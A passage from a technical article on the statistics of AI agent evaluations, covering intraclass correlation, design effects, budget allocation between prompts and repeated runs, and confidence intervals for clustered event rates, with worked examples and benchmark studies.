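| Level 2, GPT-4o | 86 | 5,504 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 129 |
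| Level 2, GPT-5 | 86 | 5,504 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 115 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 26 | 1,664 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 83 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 26 | 1,664 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 41 |

Even at the lowest ρ, 0.304, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.304 = 20.2, so 1,664 runs are worth about 83.

The paper contains two conflicting formulas for uncertainty. The first, the binomial standard error, divides by the total number of runs. The second also allows for differences between questions, so it is the right one for a claim about similar questions. The published intervals fit the second formula. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the paper gives 6.6 percent plus or minus 5.6 points, whereas the binomial formula would give plus or minus 1.2 points.

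The paper's formula for ρ, as printed, also gives too high an estimate, because it uses the plain variance of the question averages as the between-question variance. Those averages also vary by chance, which inflates the between-question variance by the within-question variance divided by the number of runs per question. Subtracting MSW before dividing by m corrects this, as in the analysis of variance above and in *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*. In the invented data, leaving out the subtraction raises the estimate of ρ from 0.46 to 0.49.

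With fewer repeats the error is larger, and it seems to explain a pattern in the paper's results. The published ρ falls steadily as the number of runs per question grows. The paper attributes this to regression to the mean and advises 8 to 16 runs per question, or at least 32 for hard tasks, before trusting the estimate. The missing subtraction alone would produce nearly the same decline, as a calculation for GPT-4o shows:

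| Runs per question | Level 1, published ρ | Level 1, predicted from the bias | Level 3, published ρ | Level 3, predicted from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Including the subtraction avoids this bias without dozens of runs per question. Without it, the bias is less than 0.01 at 64 runs, so the published values of ρ remain usable.

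### Why a high ρ is both praised and costly

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* calls a ρ of 0.75 or more "good reliability" and a ρ below 0.5 "poor", yet in the GAIA table the higher ρ always comes with the smaller effective sample size. The "good" label fits when the goal is to tell easy tasks from hard ones, because when ρ is high, one run reveals most of what can be learned about a task. For the same reason, a second run on that task adds little to an estimate of the average over all such tasks.

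*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a formula that shows the connection. The reliability of an average over m runs is mρ/(1+(m−1)ρ), and the denominator is the design effect. In the invented data, ten runs measure each prompt's rate with a reliability of 0.89, but all hundred runs together give less information about the overall rate than twenty independent runs would. The paper's clusters are different agent configurations attempting one task, so its values of ρ describe how much configurations differ and would be wrong for a design effect that corrects for shared prompts.

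*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had language models attempt each of 73 aircraft-emergency tasks three times in a simulated cockpit. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9 percent of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59.4 percent, but Qwen succeeded on all three attempts for 50.7 percent of tasks, compared with 42.5 percent for Gemini. If outcomes had been independent, both of these last figures would have been close to 21 percent. If each model's success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, ρ is about 0.78 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemini. A pilot might well prefer Qwen because it is more predictable, but its 219 runs give only about as much information about success on similar new emergencies as 86 independent runs would, compared with 105 for Gemini.

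A low ρ doesn't prove that an agent is erratic, either. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on every task has a ρ of zero, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. Researchers who want to measure consistency should also report the within-task variance, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends.

### Rare events and the wrong kind of ρ

An estimate of ρ for one event may be badly wrong for another, especially if one is much rarer. *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data* (Gulliford, Adams and colleagues, 2005) compared 188 values of ρ from British general practices. The fitted ρ rose from 0.008 for outcomes that affected 1 percent of patients to 0.075 for those that affected 40 percent. In a second collection of health studies, it rose from 0.002 to 0.046. Part of the reason is that event rates close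 to zero can't differ much between groups.

Agents follow this pattern only loosely. GPT-4o's ρ on GAIA was lowest at the level where it rarely succeeded, but Qwen3-235B had a ρ of 0.74 on a sample of 50 GAIA questions with a success rate of 13 percent. A rare event can have a ρ of 1 if one prompt in a hundred triggers it every time and the others never do. Estimating ρ separately for each event and each agent is therefore safer than reusing a value from another event or agent.

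Borrowing estimates of ρ from medicine is particularly risky. Chatfield and Farewell suggest, as a rule of thumb for medical studies, that ρ will rarely exceed the smallest of the event rate, one minus the event rate, and one third. ρ exceeds that limit in the invented dataset and for most of the measured agents. They allow for exceptions when clusters fall into groups with very different rates. This can easily happen in an agent benchmark, where the agent may solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

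A small ρ can also correspond to large differences between cluster rates. Chatfield and Farewell recommend converting ρ to the standard deviation of the cluster rates, √(ρp(1−p)), which is easier to interpret. At an average event rate p of 50 percent, a ρ of 0.04 means a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the rates follow a beta distribution, the middle 95 percent of clusters have rates between 31 and 69 percent.

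Some programs report a different ρ under the same name. Logistic models with cluster effects measure differences in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and calculate ρ as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance of the clusters' log odds. This ρ is the wrong one for calculating the design effect. Chatfield and Farewell describe a hospital trial with an infection rate of 0.04 percent, in which the analysis of variance gave a ρ of 0.0001 and the log-odds version gave 0.1. With 1,000 observations per cluster, the design effect would be 1.1 using the first value and 101 using the second. In the statistics program Stata, the command "estat icc" gives the log-odds version after a logistic model.

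### When prompts rarely repeat

Some datasets need no correction for shared prompts, whatever the value of ρ. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompts, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated standard errors for these votes with and without allowing for correlation within prompts. For pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median ratio between these standard errors was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

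This happens because the prompts almost never repeat. For a given pair of models, more than 99.9 percent of prompts had a single vote, and only one prompt in the whole dataset had two. The design effect is therefore almost exactly 1 for any ρ. The data show that shared prompts hardly widen the uncertainty, but they don't support Lee's broader conclusion that correlations between judgments are negligible. With one vote per prompt, nobody can estimate how strongly two votes on the same prompt would agree, so the Arena result wouldn't justify skipping the correction in a dataset with twenty votes per prompt.

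Votes could still be correlated for other reasons, such as one person voting many times. Lee calculates the effect in the worst case, where all votes belong to one cluster. Detecting a 55-to-45 preference with 90 percent probability takes 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of votes would raise this to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the effective sample size of a single cluster cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, which is 1,000 here.

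## Dividing a budget between new prompts and repeated runs

An evaluator who can afford a limited number of runs has to decide how many prompts to spread them over. For k prompts with m runs each, the variance of the pooled rate as an estimate for similar prompts has, as before, two parts:

Var(rate) = (variance between prompts)/k + (variance within prompts)/(km).

In the invented data, the variance is 0.083 between prompts and 0.098 within them.

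Suppose new prompts are free and only the total number of runs, n = km, is limited. Then

Var(rate) = [m × (variance between prompts) + (variance within prompts)] / n,

which is smallest at m = 1. A hundred runs on a hundred different prompts would give a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.096 for ten runs on each of ten prompts. This rule is for simple averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses an estimate in which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats, and some repeats can then be worthwhile even when prompts are free.

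Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured the effect on agents that search a collection of web pages and answer a question from what they find. They compared two ways of planning the searches and divided a budget of about 34 million tokens in three ways:

| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per search attempt | Standard error of the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
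| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise. But when the designs were compared by cost in dollars, it was no longer clear whether 446 questions were better value than 174 questions with five answers each. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on how much a new prompt costs compared with another run.

### When prompts cost more than runs

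A good agent prompt may need a working software environment and a program that checks the result, so it can cost far more than a run. Let a prompt cost c₁ and a run c₂. A budget C then pays for k = C/(c₁ + c₂m) prompts. Writing B for the variance between prompts and W for the variance within them,

Var(rate) = (B + W/m)(c₁ + c₂m)/C = (Bc₁ + Wc₂ + Bc₂m + Wc₁/m)/C.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at m² = (c₁/c₂)(W/B). Since W/B = (1−ρ)/ρ,

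m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1−ρ)/ρ].

The size of the budget affects the number of prompts but not the best number of runs on each. If the formula gives less than 1, one run per prompt is best.

With ρ = 0.46 and a prompt that costs as much as 20 runs, m is 4.8, or about 5. Aliaga and Ren (2006) use the same formula in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* to decide how many women to interview in each district. At the same cost ratio and a ρ of 0.06, the average in their surveys, the formula gives 18 women per district.

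The ten prompts and hundred runs of the invented dataset would cost as much as 300 runs. The same budget could also pay for these designs:

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 13 | 39 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.096 |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 0.120 |

Doubling or halving the best number of repeats here raises the standard error by only about 4 percent, so a rough value of ρ is good enough for planning. In the invented data, the interval for ρ is 0.16 to 0.68. The best number of runs per prompt is 10 at the low end of that interval and 3 at the high end, and any number from 3 to 10 gives a reasonable design. In the worst of the eight surveys that Aliaga and Ren checked, interviewers questioned 33 women per district when 13 would have been best, which made the intervals 11 percent wider.

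Most of the benefit of repeats comes from the first few. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which recruiting a patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The study costs 12,180 units with one measurement per patient, 9,120 with two and 8,400 with four. Beyond four, the cost rises again.

### Prediction noise and data noise

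Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the two-part variance to language models and calculated how much repeats reduce the variance when the questions stay the same. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering each four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

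Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance within and between prompts on many models and benchmarks. The variance within prompts corresponds to *prediction noise*, the variation from a model giving different answers to the same question. The variance between prompts corresponds to *data noise*, the variation from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p fits a single model's success rates across questions well, where p is the model's average success rate. This implies a ρ of 0.5, so the two kinds of noise are equally large.

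When two models are compared on the same questions, prediction noise usually adds more uncertainty to the difference between them than data noise does. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times that from data noise for two models trained from the same starting point.

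Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparisons than for estimating a single rate. If adding a prompt uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, the allocation formula gives about 9 runs per prompt for the MATH500 comparison and 27 for the SWE-bench one. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging over repeats lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to 2–4 points. All these measurements concern correct answers, so they may not apply to rule violations.

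Lowering the temperature can reduce prediction noise without additional runs, but it may not make the estimate much more precise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Ning and colleagues found that a temperature of zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3 to 3.4 percent but hardly changed the standard error. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, partly because it also changes the behaviour under test.

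### When repeats are worth buying

Once an evaluator has used every available prompt, only repeated runs can add precision. They are also the right choice for a fixed set of prompts, where the standard error keeps falling with each repeat.

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can use fewer runs in total by giving a larger share to prompts with event rates near one half, where outcomes vary most, and then averaging the prompts' event rates instead of pooling the runs. But a first round of ten runs is weak evidence for neglecting a prompt, because a prompt with a true event rate of 5 percent has no events in ten runs 60 percent of the time. For human votes between models, Lee found that concentrating effort after a screening round helps only when a few types of prompt provide most of the signal.

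Estimating ρ also requires running the same prompt more than once. With about a hundred runs and ρ near 0.46, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.11 for three runs on each of 33 prompts and 0.14 for ten runs on each of ten prompts. Estimates based on only a few repeats can still be misleading. When Ning and colleagues went from two to five search attempts per question on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance between questions fell from 69.5 to 31.6 percent.

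Planning without ρ can lead to too many repeats and too few prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two formats for giving feedback to coding models, using 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The pilot had one repeat per task, and the planning calculation treated the pairs of runs as independent of each other. In the full experiment, design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. For one model's answer length, 468 pairs held about as much information as 45 independent pairs. Lamberti concludes that more tasks rather than more repeats would have made the tests more sensitive.

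Finally, an evaluator needs repeated runs to measure consistency directly. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that all of several attempts at a task succeed, which can't be measured directly with one run per task. In the invented data, the event occurs in both of two runs on the same prompt 12 percent of the time, whereas squaring the overall rate of 22 percent would suggest about 5 percent.

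### The limit within a single cluster

Sometimes the supply of clusters is fixed. Suppose one user started every run in a log, and the claim is about users in general. Let n₀ be the number of independent runs that would give the desired precision. The evaluator needs enough runs, n, for the effective sample size to reach n₀:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) = n₀, so n = n₀(1−ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

With ρ = 0.01, matching 50 independent runs takes 99 correlated runs, matching 90 takes 891, and matching 99 takes 9,801. No finite number of correlated runs can match 100 independent ones, because the equivalent number of independent runs always stays below 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

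This is because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ for k clusters, or 1/ρ for a single cluster. If the target for a single cluster is above 1/ρ, the formula gives a negative number, which means that no sample size is enough. ρ has to be estimated from data on several users.

A design with k clusters can reach the target only if k is greater than n₀ρ. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) applies this check to a breastfeeding trial with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. If outcomes were independent, each arm would need n₀ = 385 women. At ρ = 0.005, n₀ρ is 1.9, and 22 women per team are enough. At ρ = 0.07, n₀ρ is 27, more than the 20 teams available, so the trial can't reach its target however many women each team recruits.

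### A plan for an interval of plus or minus 5 points

Suppose an evaluator expects an event rate of about 20 percent and wants a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5 points for prompts like those tested. The half-width of the interval is 1.96 standard errors, so the number of independent runs needed is

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 246.

Dividing the required number of runs, n₀ × [1 + (m−1)ρ], by m gives the number of prompts:

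k = n₀ × [ρ + (1−ρ)/m].

| Runs per prompt | Prompts needed at ρ = 0.1 | Prompts needed at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 69 | 148 |
| 10 | 47 | 136 |
| 100 | 27 | 125 |
| No limit | 25 | 123 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from 5 to 100 runs per prompt saves 23 prompts but adds 11,760 runs.

If a prompt costs as much as 20 runs, the allocation formula gives about 13 runs per prompt at ρ = 0.1 and 4 or 5 at ρ = 0.5. The plan is then 42 prompts with 13 runs each in the first case, or 148 prompts with 5 runs each in the second.

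These numbers are slightly too low because the variation between prompts has to be estimated. In *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2023) replace 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. The change matters most with fewer than about 40 clusters. For a single group of prompts, with k−1 degrees of freedom, it raises the two plans to 45 and 150 prompts. These plans cost as much as 1,485 and 3,750 runs, compared with about 5,200 for a plan with one run per prompt.

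An evaluator with no estimate of the event rate can assume 50 percent, where the variance is largest. That raises n₀ to 385 and the number of prompts by a little over half.

Ten prompts can't meet the target at either value of ρ. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be about plus or minus 9 points at ρ = 0.1 and 20 points at ρ = 0.5.

### Nine runs for a 2-point gain

Bjarnason and colleagues advise that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement with 80 percent probability, and that a 1-point improvement takes 36. By a run they mean a complete pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so nine of them are 4,500 attempts. Their calculation uses the median standard deviation between passes, 1.5 points:

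passes = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/2)² ≈ 9.

Every pass uses the same tasks, so the 1.5 points measure only prediction noise. The advice therefore holds for claims about these 500 tasks. Claims about similar tasks are also subject to data noise, which extra passes don't reduce.

How much data noise matters depends on how similar the agents are. Nine passes reduce the prediction noise in the comparison to a third of its single-pass size, just small enough to detect a 2-point gain. If data noise is a sixth of single-pass prediction noise, as Wang found for two closely related models on this benchmark, 12 passes are enough for a claim about similar tasks. If it is half, as on MATH500, data noise alone exceeds the one-third limit, so detecting a 2-point gain takes more tasks.

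## Putting an interval on a pooled event rate

A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions of a study. The share of repetitions in which it really does so is its *coverage*. Treating the hundred runs in the invented dataset as independent gives an interval of 0.22 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.041, or 0.14 to 0.30. That is much too narrow for a claim about similar prompts. The methods below give more honest intervals for such a claim, starting with the one that takes least effort. (For a claim about exactly these ten prompts, the standard error of 0.031 gives 0.16 to 0.28.)

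### One average per prompt

The simplest method is to treat the ten prompt rates as the data, which gives the standard error of 0.096 calculated earlier. With ten values, the t distribution replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26, and the interval is

0.22 ± 2.26 × 0.096 = 0.00 to 0.44.

This interval is 2.7 times as wide as the one for independent runs. It doesn't matter how runs on the same prompt are correlated, because each prompt contributes one number. Miller recommends the same approach when a model answers each question several times.

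Slightly more variation between prompts would have pushed the interval's lower limit below zero, because the interval is symmetric while the prompt rates are mostly near zero with a few high values. The agent had 22 events, so its event rate can't even be zero. Averaging first also gives every prompt the same weight, which changes what the interval estimates when prompts have different numbers of runs.

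### Scaling by the design effect

An analyst who knows only the pooled rate, the number of runs per prompt and ρ can adjust the binomial standard error for the design effect. For the invented data, the adjusted standard error is 0.094, which gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.40, or 0.01 to 0.43 with the t multiplier.

A better use of the same information is to put the effective sample size into an interval designed for proportions. The Wilson interval is a common choice because it stays between 0 and 1 and works well in small samples. Anglin, whose study of text classifiers also dealt with several texts per writer, first reduces the effective sample size to allow for the small number of clusters:

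n* = effective sample size × (1.96/t)²,

where t is the multiplier for the number of clusters minus one. The Wilson interval is then

[n*p + z²/2 ± z√(n*p(1−p) + z²/4)] / (n* + z²), with z = 1.96.

For the invented data, n* is 19.5 × (1.96/2.26)² = 14.6 and the interval is 0.08 to 0.48. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as expected for a rate this low.

Anglin tested these intervals on simulated data with a true rate of 90 percent, a ρ of about 0.1, and 5 to 50 writers. With about 30 texts per writer, an interval that ignored the clusters contained the true rate only about 65 percent of the time. With 20 writers, the closely related Agresti–Coull interval contained it 93.0 percent of the time when it used the effective sample size, and 94.7 percent when it also used the t adjustment.

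### The clustered standard error

A clustered standard error treats only the clusters as independent and lets observations within a cluster be correlated in any way. Let y be 1 for a run with an event and 0 for a run without one. For n runs with pooled rate p̂,

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over prompts [Σ over the prompt's runs (y − p̂)]².

The inner term, y − p̂, is the difference between a run's outcome and the pooled rate, which is 0.78 for a run with an event and −0.22 for a run without one. Summing these differences over a prompt's runs gives the number of events above or below what the pooled rate predicts. For the prompt with nine events, this is 9 − 2.2 = 6.8. Positive and negative differences within a prompt mostly cancel if the runs are independent, but they accumulate when the runs agree. Squaring each prompt's total and summing the squares gives 83.6 for the invented data. Dividing by n²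 = 10,000 gives a variance of 0.00836, and its square root is the standard error, 0.091.

Squaring the sum of a prompt's deviations multiplies each run's deviation by itself and by the deviation of every other run on that prompt. Over the whole dataset, the squared deviations of individual runs add up to 17.2, which divided by n² is exactly the binomial variance. The products of deviations from different runs on the same prompt add another 66.4. Miller writes the formula as the ordinary variance plus a sum over pairs in the same cluster.

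In this calculation, the prompt with nine events contributes more to the uncertainty than the other nine prompts together (46.2 of the 83.6).

Clustered standard errors were long established in the social sciences when Miller brought them to language-model evaluation in November 2024. Many benchmarks contain related questions, and Miller measured how much this matters for Anthropic's models on three of them:

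| Benchmark | Questions in the same cluster | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | Questions about one passage | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | One question in several languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | Questions about one passage | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but the correction is large for one and almost negligible for the other. How a benchmark groups its questions is therefore a poor guide to the size of the correction. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters as well as the number of questions.

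The same formula works for comparing two agents on the same prompts, with the difference between their scores in place of y.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A computer draws ten prompts at random from the ten in the data, with replacement, so some prompts can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs of each drawn prompt, calculates the pooled rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the resulting rates, which is 0.06 to 0.42 for the invented data.

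Resampling single runs instead would break up the groups of similar outcomes and give the interval for independent runs. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, because the formula gives practically the same standard error. Bootstrapping is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the median event rate across prompts.

In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per writer, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95 percent coverage, and its coverage was below 90 percent with fewer than 20 writers. A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the writers and then each writer's texts, did better. When both methods added an artificial writer with one success and one failure to stabilise the results, coverage with 20 writers was 94.7 percent for the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7 percent for the cluster bootstrap.

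The hierarchical version counts some of the noise twice, because a prompt's observed rate already includes the chance variation of its runs. In the invented data, this raises the standard error from 0.091 to 0.096, which almost exactly offsets the underestimate from having only ten prompts. The two errors don't always cancel. With about three texts per writer, Anglin found the hierarchical intervals too wide and preferred the cluster bootstrap with the artificial writer.

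### A beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model from the section on measuring ρ can also produce an interval. It requires the assumptions described there, and also that the number of runs on a prompt be unrelated to the prompt's event rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a Bayesian version. They describe the beta distribution by its mean θ, which is the event rate to be estimated, and a concentration d, which determines the correlation through ρ = 1/(1+d). Before seeing the data, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and d follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The calculation takes a few lines of code:

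1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from these starting distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to the weights, and take the middle 95 percent.

For the invented data, the interval is about 0.11 to 0.46. Its lower end is well above zero because prompts with six and nine events in ten runs would be unlikely if the average rate were very low.

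Bowyer and colleagues compared this method with others on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets from each. In the experiment with clustered questions, only the clustered Bayesian model had the right coverage at every size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely in small datasets. The paper shows these results in graphs and doesn't give the number of clusters, so it offers no threshold above which clustered errors are safe. For independent questions, it reports that the usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, so some of the shortfall in small samples isn't caused by clustering.

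The comparison favours the Bayesian model because the simulated cluster rates came from the beta distribution that the model assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true success rates that didn't match the model's starting assumption, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But the cluster rates in those tests still followed a beta distribution, whereas real prompts may fall into a large safe group and a small dangerous one.

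The starting distribution for d implies a median ρ of 0.59, which is reasonable for agents that repeat the same prompts, but only about a one in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1. Someone with many runs per user and a ρ near 0.05 should use a different starting distribution, such as one in which all values of ρ are equally likely.

The methods give these results for the invented data:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
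|---|---|---|
| Runs treated as independent | 0.041 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| One average per prompt, t multiplier | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.44 |
| Binomial error scaled by the design effect | 0.094 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Wilson interval with n* = 14.6 | – | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 0.091 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.091 | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| Bayesian beta-binomial model | – | 0.11 to 0.46 |

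The last six rows differ much less from each other than from the first, so an analyst who uses any of the six avoids the largest error.

### Why intervals fail with few clusters

Clustered standard errors and those from the cluster bootstrap are too small on average when there are few clusters. Both methods measure how far each prompt is from the pooled rate, which is calculated from those same prompts and so lies closer to them than the true rate does. With k equal clusters, the estimated variance is on average (k−1)/k times the true variance. This is why the clustered standard error for the invented data is 0.091 rather than 0.096.

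Luck in the choice of prompts is a bigger problem. If the evaluator had not drawn the prompt with nine events, the other nine prompts would have given a rate of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.067, even with the correction for few clusters. Missing the worst prompt therefore lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, which makes a misleading estimate look more precise.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real benchmark results. GSM-Symbolic contains mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in a set of templates. SWE-bench Verified takes its software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic or 40 from SWE-bench Verified, varying how many templates or repositories they came from, and checked how often a cluster bootstrap interval contained the score on the whole pool.

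| Benchmark | Clusters | Problems per cluster | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 | 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 | 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. The bootstrap was still much better than ignoring the templates. With ten templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true value 51 percent of the time.

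With few clusters, the usual first corrections are to use the t multiplier for k−1 degrees of freedom and multiply the variance by k/(k−1), where k is the number of clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, these corrections give the same interval as averaging the runs for each prompt and computing a t interval from those averages. For a 95% interval, the t multiplier is 2.09 with 20 clusters, 2.78 with five and 12.7 with two. Bowyer and colleagues object that t intervals can be too wide to be useful. When they compared two models on very few questions, the intervals for the difference in success rates were more than 1 wide. Such wide intervals fairly reflect how little two or three clusters can reveal, but they are a good reason to look for information elsewhere.

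Two more elaborate corrections are common in economics. CR2 enlarges each cluster's deviations from the fitted average to correct for the cluster's pull on that average. For a simple average over equal clusters, it is the same as the factor k/(k−1), so it is mainly useful for unequal clusters and regressions. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster but randomly flips the sign of all its deviations together, which shows how large an apparent effect could be by chance. Qiu points out that both corrections still rely on the clusters in the sample. If the sample contains no dangerous prompt, neither correction can account for the risk from such prompts.

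Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m−1)ρ). For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on separate questions gave a ρ of 0.74. For SWE-bench, results from ten agents that others had already tested on the benchmark gave 0.037. Coverage rose to between 93 and 98 percent on GSM-Symbolic and to 94 or 95 percent on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

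Using an estimate of ρ from other data works only if those data are similar enough. Qiu found that ρ varied considerably between agents on SWE-bench, and recommends a pilot with at least 15 clusters. The correction also failed when the outcome was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of 76 percent for ten templates.

### Deployment logs and very unequal clusters

In a deployment log, the clusters are usually users or automated workflows, and a few of them may account for much of the traffic. The design effect then needs a different cluster size. A user with m runs has m(m−1) ordered pairs of different runs, so the earlier derivation gives

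design effect = 1 + (Σm²/n − 1)ρ.

The quantity Σm²/n is the average size of the cluster that a randomly picked run belongs to, where a cluster is all the runs made by one user. It exceeds the average number of runs per user because most runs come from heavy users.

Suppose 200 users made 10,000 runs, with one user making 3,000 and the others about 35 each. The average is 50 runs per user, but Σm²/n is 925. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 47 and the effective sample size is about 210. Using the average cluster size instead would give a design effect of 3.45 and an effective sample size of 2,900, nearly 14 times the correct value.

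Guidance from medicine and education can mislead here because it assumes that cluster sizes vary less than they do in this log. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average cluster size when sizes vary little and the maximum as a cautious choice. For this log, the maximum would give an effective sample size of 66, which is too low. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula equivalent to the one above, 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ, where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. The review *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports little loss of power when the CV is below 0.3, but the CV in this log is 4.2.

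The heavy user's runs make the pooled rate less precise. Without them, the other 7,000 runs would be worth about 2,600 independent ones. Adding 3,000 runs reduces that to 210, because 30 percent of the estimate now depends on one person's habits. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* notes that the cost of unequal clusters depends on how the analysis weights them. What to do about the heavy user therefore depends on the target:

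- For the rate among runs by future users, who may include other heavy users, the effective sample size of 210 is the relevant one.
- For the average of users' own rates, every user gets the same weight, and the effective sample size is about 2,600. This is a different target unless heavy and light users have the same rates on average.
- If this user will certainly stay and keep making 30 percent of the runs, the analyst can estimate their rate separately and combine it with the rate for everyone else. Only the other users then represent a wider population, and the effective sample size is about 4,600.

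When users have different numbers of runs, the pooled rate is a *ratio estimator*: total events divided by total runs, where both totals would change with a different sample of users. If user c has x events in m runs, the error of the pooled rate is

p̂ − p = Σ(x − pm) / Σm.

The numerator is a sum of independent contributions, one per user. The delta method, which approximates a complicated quantity by a straight line near its expected value, here amounts to treating the denominator as fixed. That gives

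Var(p̂) ≈ Σ(x − p̂m)² / n².

Each term x − p̂m is the user's events minus the number expected at the pooled rate, so this is the same clustered standard error as before, and the formula still applies when clusters differ in size. If the pooled rate is 20 percent and the heavy user had 900 events in 3,000 runs, that user's term is 900 − 600 = 300. That term alone gives a standard error of 300/10,000, or 3 percentage points, compared with a binomial standard error of 0.4 points for the whole log.

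Even the clustered standard error is unreliable in such a log. The heavy user supplies 30 percent of the runs and pulls the pooled rate towards their own, so their distance from it is only 70 percent of their distance from everyone else's rate. The variance estimate squares this distance, which roughly halves its largest term. A low value of n²/Σm², the effective sample size at ρ = 1, is a warning sign. Here it is 10.8, so the log should be treated as having about 11 users rather than 200.

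### When the log does not identify users

Many logs omit user identities for privacy reasons. The best solution is to ask whoever holds the identities to calculate the clustered standard error and n²/Σm², since neither figure reveals who the users are.

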